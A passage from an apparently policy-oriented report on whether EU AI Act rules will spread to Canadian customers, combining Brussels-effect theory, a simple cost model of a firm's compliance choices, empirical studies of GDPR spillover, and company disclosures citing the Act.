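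The developer could avoid limb (a) by withholding the model from the EU. Limb (c) covers systems but not models on their own. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that limb (c) could apply even to a system that a foreign developer uses only internally, if the developer shares the output in the EU. The exemption for research before release would protect the company's testing in Toronto, but it would help less if staff used the unreleased system to write a market analysis and sent it to a client in Paris.

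## What theory predicts about rules spreading through markets

A foreign company that falls under the EU AI Act, like the Toronto developer in the last example, can keep its model out of the EU, sell a compliant version there and a different one elsewhere, or sell the compliant version to everyone. Only the third choice changes what Canadian customers get, and the theory of the Brussels effect is mostly about when companies make that choice.

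### From California to Brussels

The political scientist David Vogel described the mechanism in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. California had strict environmental rules and a market that manufacturers didn't want to lose. A carmaker that had to meet the state's emissions standards could often save money by building all its cars that way, so people in states with weaker rules got cleaner cars too. This "California effect" ran against the common fear that trade would lead countries to compete for business by lowering their standards.

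*The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) applied the idea to the EU and argued that only the EU could set rules for the world on its own in fields as varied as competition, privacy and health. A shorter version of the article, *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), credited Vogel but argued that work on the California effect had relied too heavily on market size and economies of scale. Size alone can't explain why the United States, which also has a huge market, exports fewer of its rules.

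An interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021), sets out five conditions that a jurisdiction has to meet together:

1. It has a large consumer market that foreign firms can't afford to give up.
2. It has regulatory capacity, meaning institutions with the expertise to write rules and the power to enforce them.
3. It has the political will to make its rules strict.
4. Its rules govern inelastic targets, such as consumers, who won't move abroad to escape a regulation as investors' money might.
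5. Firms' products or conduct are non-divisible, so that keeping different standards for different markets is impossible or doesn't pay.

### The conditions applied to AI

The EU comfortably meets the condition of market size. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) estimated that it made up at least 15 per cent of the world AI market. This estimate drew on Europe's share of AI spending in 2021 (about 20 per cent), and on what the EU's shares of the software market and world output suggested (22 and 15 per cent). AI spending has grown enormously since then, and the shares may have changed too. The Commission expected only 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems to count as high-risk and so face the strictest rules.

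A company has a reason to stay in Europe if the market there is large in absolute terms, and a reason to use the European version of its product everywhere if that market is large relative to its other sales. Canada's own size hardly matters. An American supplier will probably compare its European sales with its sales to all other customers, many of them American, and Canadians will usually get the same version as Americans.

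The evidence on the EU's regulatory capacity is mixed. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, credit the EU with decades of experience in product safety, on which the AI Act draws. But the Commission's original draft required training data to be "free of errors and complete", which is close to impossible for any large dataset, and Siegmann and Anderljung took this as a sign of limited expertise. The Commission also expected each member state to hire only 1 to 25 extra people for enforcement. The postponement of the high-risk duties in 2026 suggests that these doubts were reasonable.

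Almada and Radu found the Act demanding on prohibited practices, high-risk systems and the most capable general-purpose models, but light on everything else. Other jurisdictions can go further on particular points, as China did with algorithms that recommend online content. A European rule that is stricter than others on only one point can still spread on that point, provided it doesn't conflict with what other countries require. On frontier models, the EU now has some competition from American states, and a developer that satisfies the EU may not satisfy auditors in Illinois.

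Consumers are about as inelastic a target for AI rules as they are for other rules, because hardly anyone would leave the EU to get a better chatbot. The "output" provision in Article 2 also makes it harder for a company to avoid the Act by serving Europeans from abroad. Business customers can relocate more easily. A manufacturer that dislikes the rules on AI in machinery could build its next factory outside the EU, although Siegmann and Anderljung thought moving an existing one would rarely be worth the expense.

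The Act itself also allows some elasticity. A provider whose product falls within a listed high-risk use may be able to declare that its system poses no high risk, and Almada and Radu point out that this requires no outside approval. Developers of general-purpose models have less flexibility, because the "systemic risk" label doesn't depend on their assessment.

Bradford regards non-divisibility as the condition that explains most of the spillover, and distinguishes three kinds. Legal non-divisibility arises when a company can't confine an action to one country. For example, two global firms can't merge in Canada and stay separate in Europe, so the strictest competition authority decides for everyone. Technical non-divisibility arises when engineers can't easily separate the service by region. Economic non-divisibility arises when they can, but the company would lose too much in economies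 of scale.

Whether companies apply a European AI rule in other markets depends largely on how early in development they would have to "fork" the product into two versions, to use Siegmann and Anderljung's term. Late forks are cheap. When European rules on driver assistance changed, Tesla used a software update to limit Autopilot in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A notice telling users that they are talking to a machine is also a late fork, since the company can limit it to people with European internet addresses. If a rule affects training data, the fork comes early and is expensive, because the company may have to train and maintain two models.

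One of the draft Act's data rules could have discouraged companies from following it outside Europe. It required the data for high-risk systems to reflect the geographical setting in which people would use those systems. If regulators read that strictly, companies would have to train on European data for Europe. They would then have a separate European version anyway, and little reason to offer it in Canada.

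### The firm's choice as a small model

Four quantities can show how these conditions interact. Let R be the firm's profit from the EU market before compliance costs, C the cost of complying there, D the cost of keeping two versions, and L the loss from applying EU rules to customers elsewhere. L includes extra running costs and any sales the firm loses because the compliant product is more expensive or less useful. Profit from the rest of the world is otherwise the same in every case, so the comparison can omit it.

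- Leaving the EU market yields 0.
- Two versions yield R − C − D.
- One version yields R − C − L.

Spillover occurs only when one version is the best of these options. That requires L to be smaller than D, and R to be larger than C + L. Siegmann and Anderljung describe the same decision with more categories of cost. The following figures are invented, in millions of dollars:

| R | C | D | L | Leave | Two versions | One version | Best choice |
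|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | One version |
| 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Two versions |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.4 | Leave |

The firm pays C whether it keeps one version or two, so C doesn't affect that choice. If nothing else changes, a more expensive European rule therefore makes the firm more likely to leave the European market, but doesn't make spillover more likely. In practice, a costlier rule may also raise D, by requiring the firm to split the versions early, or L, by requiring more work for each customer.

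L usually grows with the number of customers outside the EU, while much of D is a fixed cost. Suppose the firm in the first row triples its sales outside Europe, and L triples with them, from 0.3 to 0.9. The firm is now in the position of the second row, and its Canadian customers lose the European protections. This is most likely where compliance takes human labour. Siegmann and Anderljung compare such work with content moderation, for which Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 people by one estimate in 2021. Facebook needs more moderators as it gains users, unless software can do the job.

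The Calgary hiring-software firm with a single client in Stuttgart resembles the case in the third row. One contract may not cover the cost of a conformity assessment. If it doesn't, the firm does better to drop the client, and nothing changes for its Canadian customers. The theory therefore predicts more spillover into Canada from large foreign suppliers than from small Canadian exporters.

A firm can also make this choice separately for each requirement. *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, written by Alex Engler for the American think tank Brookings in 2022, considers a developer that builds hiring systems for clients in many countries. Once the developer has written code to log what a system does, it may as well keep logs for every client. Human oversight and active quality management cost money for every system, so it may provide those only in Europe. A Canadian job applicant would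 then get only some of the European protections.

### What the model leaves out

Reputation can turn L into a gain. Buyers in Australia and New Zealand, for instance, treat the EU's CE mark as a sign of quality. If compliance brings in an extra 0.2 million from customers elsewhere, L is −0.2, and one version in the third row yields 0.1 instead of −0.4. The firm would then comply even though the European market alone didn't cover the cost. Customers may also punish a company for treating them worse than Europeans. Nestlé has faced criticism of this kind over its products in some developing countries, and Bradford thinks some firms can't risk signaling that other consumers matter less.

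Liability mostly pushes in the same direction. A company that tests its product for European regulators may find a fault that also exists in the version it sells elsewhere. If it does nothing and someone gets hurt, a court may ask why it ignored a known danger. Siegmann and Anderljung make this point about American courts, and it seems just as relevant to a Canadian negligence claim. They also speculate that a company might respond by making the versions differ more, so that findings about the European one wouldn't apply to the others.

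The calculation also depends on which laws a firm expects. A Canadian firm that expects Parliament to pass something like AIDA within a few years would have to pay for similar safeguards anyway, so adopting the European ones now costs it less than L suggests. The opposite applies if it expects the EU to weaken or delay its rules again.

The model also assumes that a firm selling in Europe obeys the law there. If the firm in the first row ignored the rules, it would keep 2.0 million minus its expected fines. With a 10 per cent chance of a 5 million fine, the expected loss is 0.5 million, which leaves the firm with 1.5 million, more than it earns by complying. Weak enforcement in Europe can therefore prevent spillover to Canada, because the firm never builds the compliant version.

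### The 2022 forecast

Siegmann and Anderljung applied this reasoning to the draft that the Commission had published in April 2021. They expected a de facto effect from some parts of it and not from others:

| Part of the draft | Expected to spread? | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices and other products under EU safety law | Likely | Device makers tend to sell one product worldwide, and repeating safety studies is expensive |
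| General-purpose models | Likely for some | Training two models is costly, but the draft didn't yet cover them |
| Software for hiring and managing workers | Plausible | A trusted standard helps in a controversial field, but firms may adapt systems to each region |
| Legal software and biometric identification | Perhaps | Buyers may want proof of the strictest standard |
| Credit scoring, infrastructure and government uses | Unlikely | Suppliers mostly serve one country or region |
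| Notices about chatbots and generated content | Likely for some, but weakly | Notices are cheap to show everywhere, and also cheap to confine to Europe |
| Bans | Mostly unlikely | A firm can withdraw the product from Europe and sell it elsewhere |

They also thought that the documentation, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems were likely to spread, because a company that has done the work once can reuse it at little cost. They thought the same of risk management, because companies tend to run one process for the whole business. The data requirements might or might not spread, depending on whether they led companies to train on local data.

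The forecast is hard to score, so for now it is useful mainly for its reasoning. Its predictions are hedged with words such as "likely" and "perhaps", and the law has changed since it was written. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models, which removed one of the forecast's main uncertainties. Its predictions about regulated products were among its most confident, but the duties on AI inside those products haven't begun.

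### Reasons to expect a weaker effect

In an analysis for Brookings, Engler predicted a more limited effect than EU policymakers hoped for. Among high-risk services, he expected the Act to affect international platforms outside the EU more than local software. LinkedIn's systems for recommending candidates learn from one worldwide network of users, so the company can't easily isolate a European part. A developer that already builds separate hiring models for different jobs and languages can limit its compliance to the models the Act covers. European rules might therefore benefit a Canadian who looks for work on LinkedIn but not one who applies through a local employer's software.

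Engler did expect the rules for regulated products to have worldwide effects, since it is cheapest for factories to make one version of a product. But he doubted that the EU would write those rules alone. European standards bodies work closely with international ones, and exporters from the United States, Japan and China have a strong incentive to help write the standards. Canada, which is funding its own standards work, therefore has some chance to influence the technical details of the EU law.

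Engler disagreed with Siegmann and Anderljung about notices telling users that they are talking to a chatbot. He thought most websites would show the notices to everyone because adding one is trivial, but he was less sure about phone apps, which companies often already tailor to each country. Siegmann and Anderljung replied that showing the notice only to Europeans is trivial too. In the model's terms, L and D are both close to zero, so the outcome depends on small factors such as whether users come to see an undisclosed bot as dishonest.

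Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, argues that AI differs from the online platforms on which much of the theory rests. A social network becomes more useful as more people join, so its owner has a strong reason not to split it by region. AI applications have no such network effects, and customers can replace one model with another fairly easily. Crum expects a fragmented market in which intermediaries adapt systems to particular users, and these firms can make different versions for different countries without much trouble.

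This is persuasive for applications but less so for the models underneath them. Almada and Radu observe that few companies have the data and computing power to train large models, and that most providers build on what those companies offer. A small firm in Halifax can't get a separate Canadian version of someone else's model. If the developer changes how it trains the model to satisfy the EU, the change reaches Canadian products that no European rule covers. But Crum mentions that efficient models such as China's DeepSeek have weakened the advantage of scale, which would give customers more alternatives. How much spreads this way also depends on which duties apply to the model and which to the finished product.

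Crum also argues that the Act gives other countries little to copy, because apart from the bans and a few transparency duties it mostly prescribes procedures and leaves the standards for later. He prefers the theory of "experimentalist governance", which Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin developed to describe governments that face a common problem without knowing what works. Each government tries its own approach, watches the others' results and borrows selectively. In this account, the EU is learning along with everyone else. Its decision to amend the Act in 2026, before the main duties had begun, fits that account well.

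Mutual learning and the Brussels effect are not strict alternatives, though. Crum places them on a spectrum, and learning among governments explains little about what companies do. Bradford stresses that firms can converge on one rule while governments still disagree. Canada's Parliament could study the AI Act and reject it, and Canadians might still use products built to comply with it.

In *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, a chapter from late 2025, Stanford University research scholar Mok finds the effect weaker for AI than it was for e-commerce and social media. He argues that governments now interfere more with the market forces on which the effect depends. They want their own models, trained on their own languages and cultures, and the United States and China are competing through subsidies and export controls. Some European companies and politicians also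 complain that the Act burdens start-ups. Mok says the size of the European market matters as much for AI as before, and he doesn't claim that the market has become less attractive.

Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, likewise expects the Act to have less influence than the GDPR. Almada separates "friction", such as a foreign government's lack of the expertise to apply such complex rules, from "active resistance". The businesses that would spread European rules under Bradford's theory may lobby against them instead, and legislators may avoid the EU's approach to develop their own. Such resistance matters more for the de jure effect than for the de facto one, since a company can follow European rules in a country that has rejected them. AI models built for a single country are a more direct obstacle to the de facto effect. A developer that trained and sold a model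 only for Canada would have no European profits to protect, so R would be zero.

### Whether the spread would be an improvement

Almada and Radu accept that the Act will probably have a limited Brussels effect, mainly on high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They worry about the quality of the rules that would spread. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the Act largely on its power to regulate the single market and borrowed its method from product safety law, which treats risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. This method suits a machine that might crush someone's hand, but it is much harder to quantify an affront to dignity, or many small intrusions that become serious only in combination.

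The method also leaves much to private parties. Providers have to turn abstract legal requirements into software, and they usually check the result themselves. Private bodies write the standards that guide them, in technical discussions that are seldom open to the public. If customers around the world take conformity with the Act as proof that a system respects people's rights, developers may neglect whatever the standards omit. Foreign legislators who copy the Act could reproduce these gaps, even though most of them, unlike the EU, have the power to protect rights directly.

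For a country without an AI statute, incomplete protection may still be better than none. The objection is stronger where Canadian law already requires more than the European standards. For example, an employer could lose a human rights complaint over its hiring software even if the software had passed a European conformity assessment. The assessment would do harm if the employer concluded from it that there was no need to check the software against Canadian human rights law.

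## What measurements after the GDPR found

The GDPR gave researchers a way to test these predictions. It began to apply across the EU on 25 May 2018, with much larger fines than the law it replaced. Many of the companies it covered also had customers it did not protect. If companies began treating Canadians or Americans better around then, the GDPR may have been the reason.

In most of the studies, researchers measure what companies do before and after the law, and compare the people or firms it covers with those it doesn't. Economists usually treat the uncovered group as a control. They subtract its change from the covered group's change and attribute the remainder to the law.

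This method fails when there is spillover. If Canadians gain as much as Europeans, subtracting one gain from the other gives zero, the same result as if the GDPR had helped no one. Researchers therefore have to look for a change in the uncovered group and rule out other causes one by one. That was hard in 2018 because other events that year could also have caused a change. In March, newspapers revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, and in June California passed its own privacy law.

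### Access requests from Canadians

European and Canadian privacy law both let people ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. Mahieu, Asghari and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Brussels Effect through Access Requests*, used this right to test whether the GDPR had changed how companies treated Canadians. Canada suited the test because its federal law on access requests was the same before and after the GDPR.

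Between 19 April and 11 May 2018, nine people in Canada and eight in the EU sent 80 requests to airlines and social media companies. The participants were the researchers, their colleagues and some acquaintances. In each letter, they asked for their data, its sources, why the company used it, who received it and how long the company would keep it. The researchers classed each response as "facilitative" or "restrictive" based on its speed, its detail and how helpful the staff were. This test is more lenient than legal compliance, which many companies would have failed for lateness alone, since a substantive answer took a median of 62 days and the law allowed about a month.

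Participants abandoned four requests when companies asked for more identification. Of the remaining 76, 44 came from Canada and 32 from Europe. Companies gave a facilitative response to 14 of the Canadian requests (32 per cent) and 13 of the European ones (41 per cent). The gap largely disappears in comparisons within a single company. Twenty companies received requests from both places, and 12 of them gave both people much the same answer. Of the other eight, four treated the European better and four treated the Canadian better. Google gave a Canadian a list of IP addresses associated with logins but didn't give one to a European, and Microsoft did the opposite. Mahieu and colleagues attribute such differences to which employee happened to answer the letter.

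This shows roughly equal treatment in 2018, but not whether treatment had improved. To assess that, the researchers used two studies from 2013. Among social media companies, facilitative responses rose from 1 in 11 to 5 in 21 for Canadians, and from 5 in 28 to 5 in 17 for Europeans. The Canadian baseline is so small that, even if nothing had changed, chance would produce a rise at least as large as the Canadian one about three times in ten. The earlier Canadian study included no airlines.

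The researchers then fitted a statistical model to 124 requests from both years, allowing for the company, its sector, the location of its headquarters and the persistence of the person asking. The odds of a facilitative response were 2.37 times as high in 2018 as in 2013 where EU law did not apply, and 2.5 times as high where it did. The probability rose by less than the odds. At the lower ratio, a Canadian with a 25 per cent chance of a facilitative response in 2013 would have had a chance of about 44 per cent in 2018.

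The model estimated an 82 per cent probability that responses outside EU law had improved, and a 91 per cent probability for those under it. The model only compares one year with another, so the 82 per cent is not the probability that the GDPR caused the improvement.

Companies might have become better at handling requests over five years for reasons unrelated to the GDPR, for instance by building tools that let users download their own data. Mahieu and colleagues reply that responses to Europeans improved by about the same amount. This explanation would therefore mean that the GDPR hadn't helped Europeans either, which they find unlikely. Their argument isn't conclusive, because a general improvement would produce the same pattern.

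The timing of changes to privacy policies is more convincing. Almost every company in the sample rewrote its policy in April or May 2018, and most showed Canadians and Europeans the same one. The number of policies that mentioned the right to complain to a regulator rose from 9 of 33 before the GDPR to 34 of 35 afterwards. The GDPR is the most plausible reason that airlines and social networks made these changes in the same two months.

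If the GDPR did improve the responses, it probably did so through enforcement. The right of access was nearly the same in the old European law, the new one and Canada's PIPEDA, but the possible penalties were very different. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, while Canada's Privacy Commissioner could not impose fines. Mahieu and colleagues infer that companies built better procedures because they expected European regulators to be strict, and then used those procedures for everyone. They also warn that the effect could fade without strict enforcement, citing a study of app companies in Germany in which compliance was higher in March 2018 than in 2019.

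Some later evidence suggests that the procedures lasted, at least in Europe. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025) compared major online services in 2018 and 2023 and found the access-request process satisfactory at nearly all of them, although the amount of data they provided varied greatly. No comparable follow-up for Canadians appears to exist.

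### Tracking on websites

When someone opens a news site, the page may load an advertisement from one company and a visitor counter from another. Each third party can learn about the visit, and some place a cookie, a small file that lets them recognise the same device later. The site's owner decides which third parties to include, so if the owner includes fewer, visitors benefit without having to ask for anything.

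Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. They sorted the sites by where their owners and audiences were, which gave three groups that the GDPR covered and one that it didn't. For each group, they fitted one trend line before 25 May 2018 and another after, and measured the jump between the two at that date.

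| Website's owner | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in third-party domains | Change in those that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the EU | In the EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| In the EU | Outside the EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | In the EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The last row is the evidence of spillover. It covers 68,567 sites, so the estimate is far more precise than any in the Canadian study, but the effect is small. These sites contacted about 15 third-party domains on average, so a fall of 2.2 per cent is roughly one fewer domain for every three sites.

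The drop also didn't last. The number of third parties that sites contacted had been rising for years, and it soon began rising again. By November 2018, sites outside the GDPR's scope were contacting more third parties than they had just before it applied. Their use of third-party cookies had also returned to its earlier level by about October, while it stayed lower on sites that the GDPR covered. Cookie use then fell in all four groups. Apple had released a version of Safari with stronger tracking protection in September, and Firefox followed in October, so Peukert and colleagues suspect that websites or their suppliers were reacting to the browser changes.

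They also checked whether the Cambridge Analytica scandal could explain the fall in May. If it did, sites should have cut connections to Facebook in particular, starting in March. Connections to Facebook did fall after the news broke, except among sites outside the GDPR's scope, but they fell much further when the GDPR began to apply. Connections to other companies fell then too.

It is less clear why sites that the GDPR didn't cover reacted. Many owners couldn't be sure that it didn't cover them, because courts and regulators had not yet settled when a foreign site "targets" Europeans. The researchers also had to guess each site's audience from its language, domain name and traffic rankings. Some of the 2.2 per cent may therefore reflect owners' caution about a law that might apply to them, rather than any saving from running one version of a site.

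Websites have since become good at treating visitors differently by country. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) compared visits to 525 popular sites from different countries. Visits from Germany and Spain produced 50.5 per cent fewer connections to trackers than visits from countries outside the EU. About 28 per cent of the sites showed a cookie banner in every country, and the rest showed one mainly in EU countries or nowhere. The study calls this a "Brussels shield", because the law protects people in the EU but does little for anyone else.

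The two results are compatible because Peukert and colleagues measured change over time, while *Global Web, Local Privacy?* measured differences between places. People outside the EU may encounter somewhat fewer trackers than they would have without the GDPR, even though they encounter about twice as many as Germans do. But the large gap shows that tracking is a divisible product, meaning that companies can vary it from place to place.

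A banner is also weak evidence of protection. In Germany, visitors who ignored the banner had 48.5 per cent fewer tracker connections, presumably because many sites there wait for consent. A site could show the same banner elsewhere and start tracking before the visitor clicks anything. Visitors elsewhere also gain little from European law if a website breaks it even in Europe. Smeets, Campobasso and Zannone simulated visits to 535 websites from the EU, the UK, California and Canada, tested them against each place's privacy laws and found widespread violations.

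### Written policies

Outsiders can count trackers but can't see most of what a company does with the data it collects, so several researchers have studied privacy policies, which are public and easy to compare. In *Contracting for Personal Data*, Davis and Marotta-Wurgler (2019) found that the kinds of terms the GDPR covers became more protective in American policies between 2014 and 2018, while terms it doesn't cover became less so. This helps rule out a general rise in concern about privacy as the cause, since that should have improved both. But commitments on data accuracy and "privacy by design" weakened, even though the GDPR has rules on both.

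The same researchers then compared companies' US and EU privacy policies. *Filling the Void* (Marotta-Wurgler and Davis, 2024) reports that 75 per cent of the firms in their sample used the same policy on both websites. The sample had 177 firms, according to *Catching Spills*, an NYU Law interview with the two researchers. The firms that used the same policy apparently did not take advantage of laxer American law.

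Frankenreiter's study of American websites, *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022), reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It tracked the privacy policies of 693 websites every week from late 2017 to October 2019, including 357 of the most visited sites in the United States. Around May 2018, the American policies grew about 17 per cent longer, while the European ones grew about 60 per cent longer. More than a third of the American sites added no new text between April and July.

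Frankenreiter also had a smaller set of policies read by hand, which matters because a longer policy isn't necessarily more protective. The coders checked each policy for nine items that the GDPR requires, such as the right to have data erased, and recorded whether the company limited each item to Europeans. By October 2018, 52 of 150 American sites met more than half of the requirements for European users, but only 10 did so for American users.

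Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from how they define equal treatment. Pinterest showed everyone the same policy, but its passage on seeing, correcting and deleting data opened by limiting those rights to users in Europe. The Canadian study found a similar clause in the policy of WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. Someone comparing only the documents would call such a policy uniform, while Frankenreiter would count it as favouring Europeans. The studies also used different samples, so this may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a Canadian who reads a GDPR-style policy can't assume that its rights extend to Canada.

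Some companies kept separate American and European policies. Amazon rewrote its policies for Britain and Germany in May 2018 but did not change the American one. Of 67 services in Frankenreiter's data that had both an American and a European policy, 33 added substantially more new text to the European one.

Companies can also withdraw a right they have extended. In April 2018, Airbnb's American policy let any user ask the company to erase their personal information. By January 2019, it limited this to users "in certain jurisdictions". Facebook moved in a similar direction before the GDPR took effect by replacing its European subsidiary with an American company as the provider for users in Africa, Asia, Australia and the Middle East. Some commentators thought it wanted to keep those users from relying on European enforcement.

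Companies' practices may also differ from their policies. In April 2018, Facebook promised to use facial recognition only for people who turned it on, but US authorities later alleged that it was already on for many Americans. People in the EU had to opt in, and the BBC reported at the time that Facebook also asked Canadians for consent. Studies of American users may therefore understate how well some companies treat Canadians, whose own law already required consent for many uses of personal data.

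### Which companies extended the rules

Frankenreiter found that among 70 American sites that had strengthened their policies, those with more visitors were more likely to give Americans and Europeans the same rights. The cost model predicts the opposite, that large firms are more likely to run two versions of a product. The share of visitors from the EU made no clear difference, although the theory predicts one.

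Reputation may explain this better than cost. Dating and adult sites, whose customers have obvious reasons to care about privacy, were especially likely to extend the new rights. The largest companies may have wanted to persuade American politicians that they didn't need a privacy law. Frankenreiter's sample of 70 sites is too small to separate these motives. But a company that extends rights for its reputation can withdraw them when the public loses interest, without rebuilding anything.

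Marotta-Wurgler and Davis put more weight on compliance costs, finding that firms were more likely to extend a protection when it was cheap to provide. In the interview with NYU Law, however, they said the strongest predictor was whether a firm had a physical presence in the EU. They suggest this is because European staff persuade their American colleagues to take the GDPR seriously. There may also be a legal reason, since the GDPR can cover Americans' data when a firm has a European office. Some of the apparent spillover would then be ordinary compliance.

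Peukert and colleagues found that the fall in third-party connections came mostly from less popular websites, with little sign of a fall among the top thousand. The owner of a small site can remove an advertising or analytics tool in minutes, and may prefer that to paying a lawyer to find out whether the GDPR applies. The owner of a large site can afford the lawyer and earns more from the tool. So large companies seem to have been more willing than small ones to extend rights on paper, but less willing to reduce tracking.

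Counting sites can also understate how many people are affected. Only 10 of 150 American sites gave Americans most of the rights that Frankenreiter counted, but four of the five largest online service providers chose to apply their new policies globally. A typical internet user spends far more time with those companies than with most of the other sites in the sample.

*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) estimates the GDPR's cost to exporters by comparing firms around the world with more and less exposure to EU markets, before and after the regulation. Profits at more exposed firms fell by about 8 per cent relative to less exposed firms, and sales by about 2 per cent. Small technology firms lost almost twice as much profit as the average, while large ones were relatively unaffected. These results are for firms that sell to Europe and don't show whether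 customers elsewhere gained better privacy. They suggest that the GDPR burdens a small Canadian firm selling to Europe more than a large American supplier whose products Canadians use.

Peukert and colleagues found that size was also an advantage among companies that supply tracking tools. Google lost some business after the GDPR, but its competitors lost more, so its market share rose. *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation (GDPR)* argues that any assessment of the law has to count losses of competition and innovation along with gains in privacy. An assessment of spillover has to do the same, since it may bring Canadians fewer new products as well as better privacy protection.

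### From data protection to AI

Across these studies, written statements spread furthest. Publishing the same privacy policy everywhere costs almost nothing once lawyers have written it. Rights that people must claim, such as access to their data, spread where companies had automated the process or Canadian law already gave people the same right. Where American law gave people no such right, many companies wrote clauses reserving it for Europeans. Changes to tracking reached people who had never heard of the GDPR, but they were small and brief where the law didn't apply.

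The AI equivalent of a privacy policy is documentation, such as a company's published description of how it tests its models. The GDPR evidence suggests that these documents will reach Canada easily. It gives much less reason to expect that Europeans' ability to demand an explanation of an automated decision will extend to Canadians, because each explanation takes work and a company can ask where the person lives before providing one.

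Technical rules for AI are harder to compare with the GDPR. A website can load or block a tracker on each visit, so it can easily treat Germans and Canadians differently. To keep a change in training data to one country, a company would have to split off a separate model early in development, which is expensive. Such changes are therefore more likely to spread than anything in the GDPR studies. But many safeguards are filters and settings outside the model, which a company can switch on for one country at a time. The tracking results are probably a good guide to whether those safeguards will spread.

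The Canadian study is the closest to this report's subject, but its findings may be the least transferable to AI. Canadians already had a right of access in 2018, and the GDPR seems to have given companies a stronger reason to respect it. Canada has no equivalent duties for most AI systems, so companies would have to choose to extend the European duties to Canadians. That is closer to the position of Americans in Frankenreiter's study, where most companies chose not to extend the GDPR's protections to them.

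Enforcement probably matters for the EU AI Act too, as it did for the GDPR. Under the directive that preceded the GDPR, each member state wrote its own version of the rules. Siegmann and Anderljung think this divided the European market and so weakened any de facto effect the directive had abroad, though they found no studies that measured such an effect. The AI Act avoids much of this problem because it applies directly in every member state, and the AI Office supervises general-purpose models centrally. But companies rewrote their privacy policies within weeks of the GDPR's starting date, rather than when legislators adopted the law two years earlier. If they respond to the AI Act the same way, researchers will have little to measure for high-risk systems until close to December 2027.

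Spillover from AI rules will also be harder to measure than spillover from the GDPR. Anyone can visit a website through connections in Berlin and Toronto and count the trackers. Researchers can similarly send a chatbot the same questions from both cities and compare the notices and answers. But they can't tell from the answers what tests the developer ran before release or what it removed from the training data. For that, they depend largely on what companies choose or are required to disclose.

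## What companies disclose and do under the EU AI Act

Much of the evidence on how companies have responded to the EU AI Act comes from what they publish about themselves. *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, collects such disclosures from 2,972 companies, 600 of them in North America. The Foundation, the charitable arm of the Toronto-based information company Thomson Reuters, also searched the data for references to the EU AI Act. Hajdari reported the results for the broadcaster Euronews in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*.

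### How many companies cite the Act

Hajdari reports that nearly half of the companies citing the Act are based outside the EU. But few companies cite it. Only 13 per cent of the 2,973 companies in this analysis publicly claim to follow a formal framework for governing AI, such as a law, a technical standard or a set of principles. The counts below are estimates because the Foundation rounded its percentages. The last column gives the range of possible counts.

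| Group | Reported share | Estimated companies | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have an AI governance framework | 13% of the sample | 386 | 372–401 |
| Cite the EU AI Act | 53% of those with a framework | 205 | 195–215 |
| Cite the Act and are based outside the EU | 47% of those citing it | 96 | 91–102 |
| Cite the Act and are based in the United States | 35% of the non-EU group | 34 | 31–36 |
| Cite the Act and are based in North America | Just under 40% of the non-EU group | 38 | – |

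About 96 companies, or 3 per cent of the sample, are based outside the EU and cite the Act. Subtracting the American companies from the North American ones leaves about four from Canada and any other country the Foundation counts as North American. That is too few to draw conclusions about Canadian companies as a group. TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, appears in three of the case studies in *Responsible AI in practice*, but those studies deal with diversity, skills training and the environment.

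Dividing these estimates by the number of companies in each region better shows how far the Act's influence extends. About 6 per cent of North American companies and 2 per cent of Asian companies cite it. At least 16 per cent of companies in continental Europe are EU companies that cite it. Rates also vary by industry. One in five American information technology companies in the data cites the Act, the highest rate in any American sector. The Foundation concludes that the Brussels effect in AI is "not yet broad-based" and is strongest where companies have the most to gain in the European market, as the theory predicts.

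The researchers had a large language model read each company's public material, including annual reports and web pages on responsible AI, and told it to record an answer only where the evidence was explicit. Analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries. A company with good safeguards that it had never written about would score badly unless it added them to its entry.

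The report gives inconsistent figures for the share of companies with a framework. A figure on one page puts it at 28.7 per cent, but the text beside it says that nearly nine in ten companies don't publicly commit to one. The 13 per cent given elsewhere in the report is almost certainly right, because the report also states that 43.7 per cent of companies have an AI strategy and that about 27 per cent of those have a framework too, which is about 12 per cent of the sample.

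The researchers also favoured companies with a high market value and many employees, so the data contain few firms like the Calgary one with a single client in Stuttgart. A small exporter may know a lot about the Act because a customer asked about it, yet publish nothing about it.

### What a citation can show

A company that cites the Act hasn't necessarily complied with it. Companies could hardly have complied yet with the duties for high-risk systems, which begin in December 2027. (Hajdari gives August 2026, the date before the postponement.) King & Spalding's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) quotes the European Commission's research centre, which acknowledged that "only implementation can answer" how companies will meet the requirements in practice. The law firm considers the Act's burdens on foreign companies untested.

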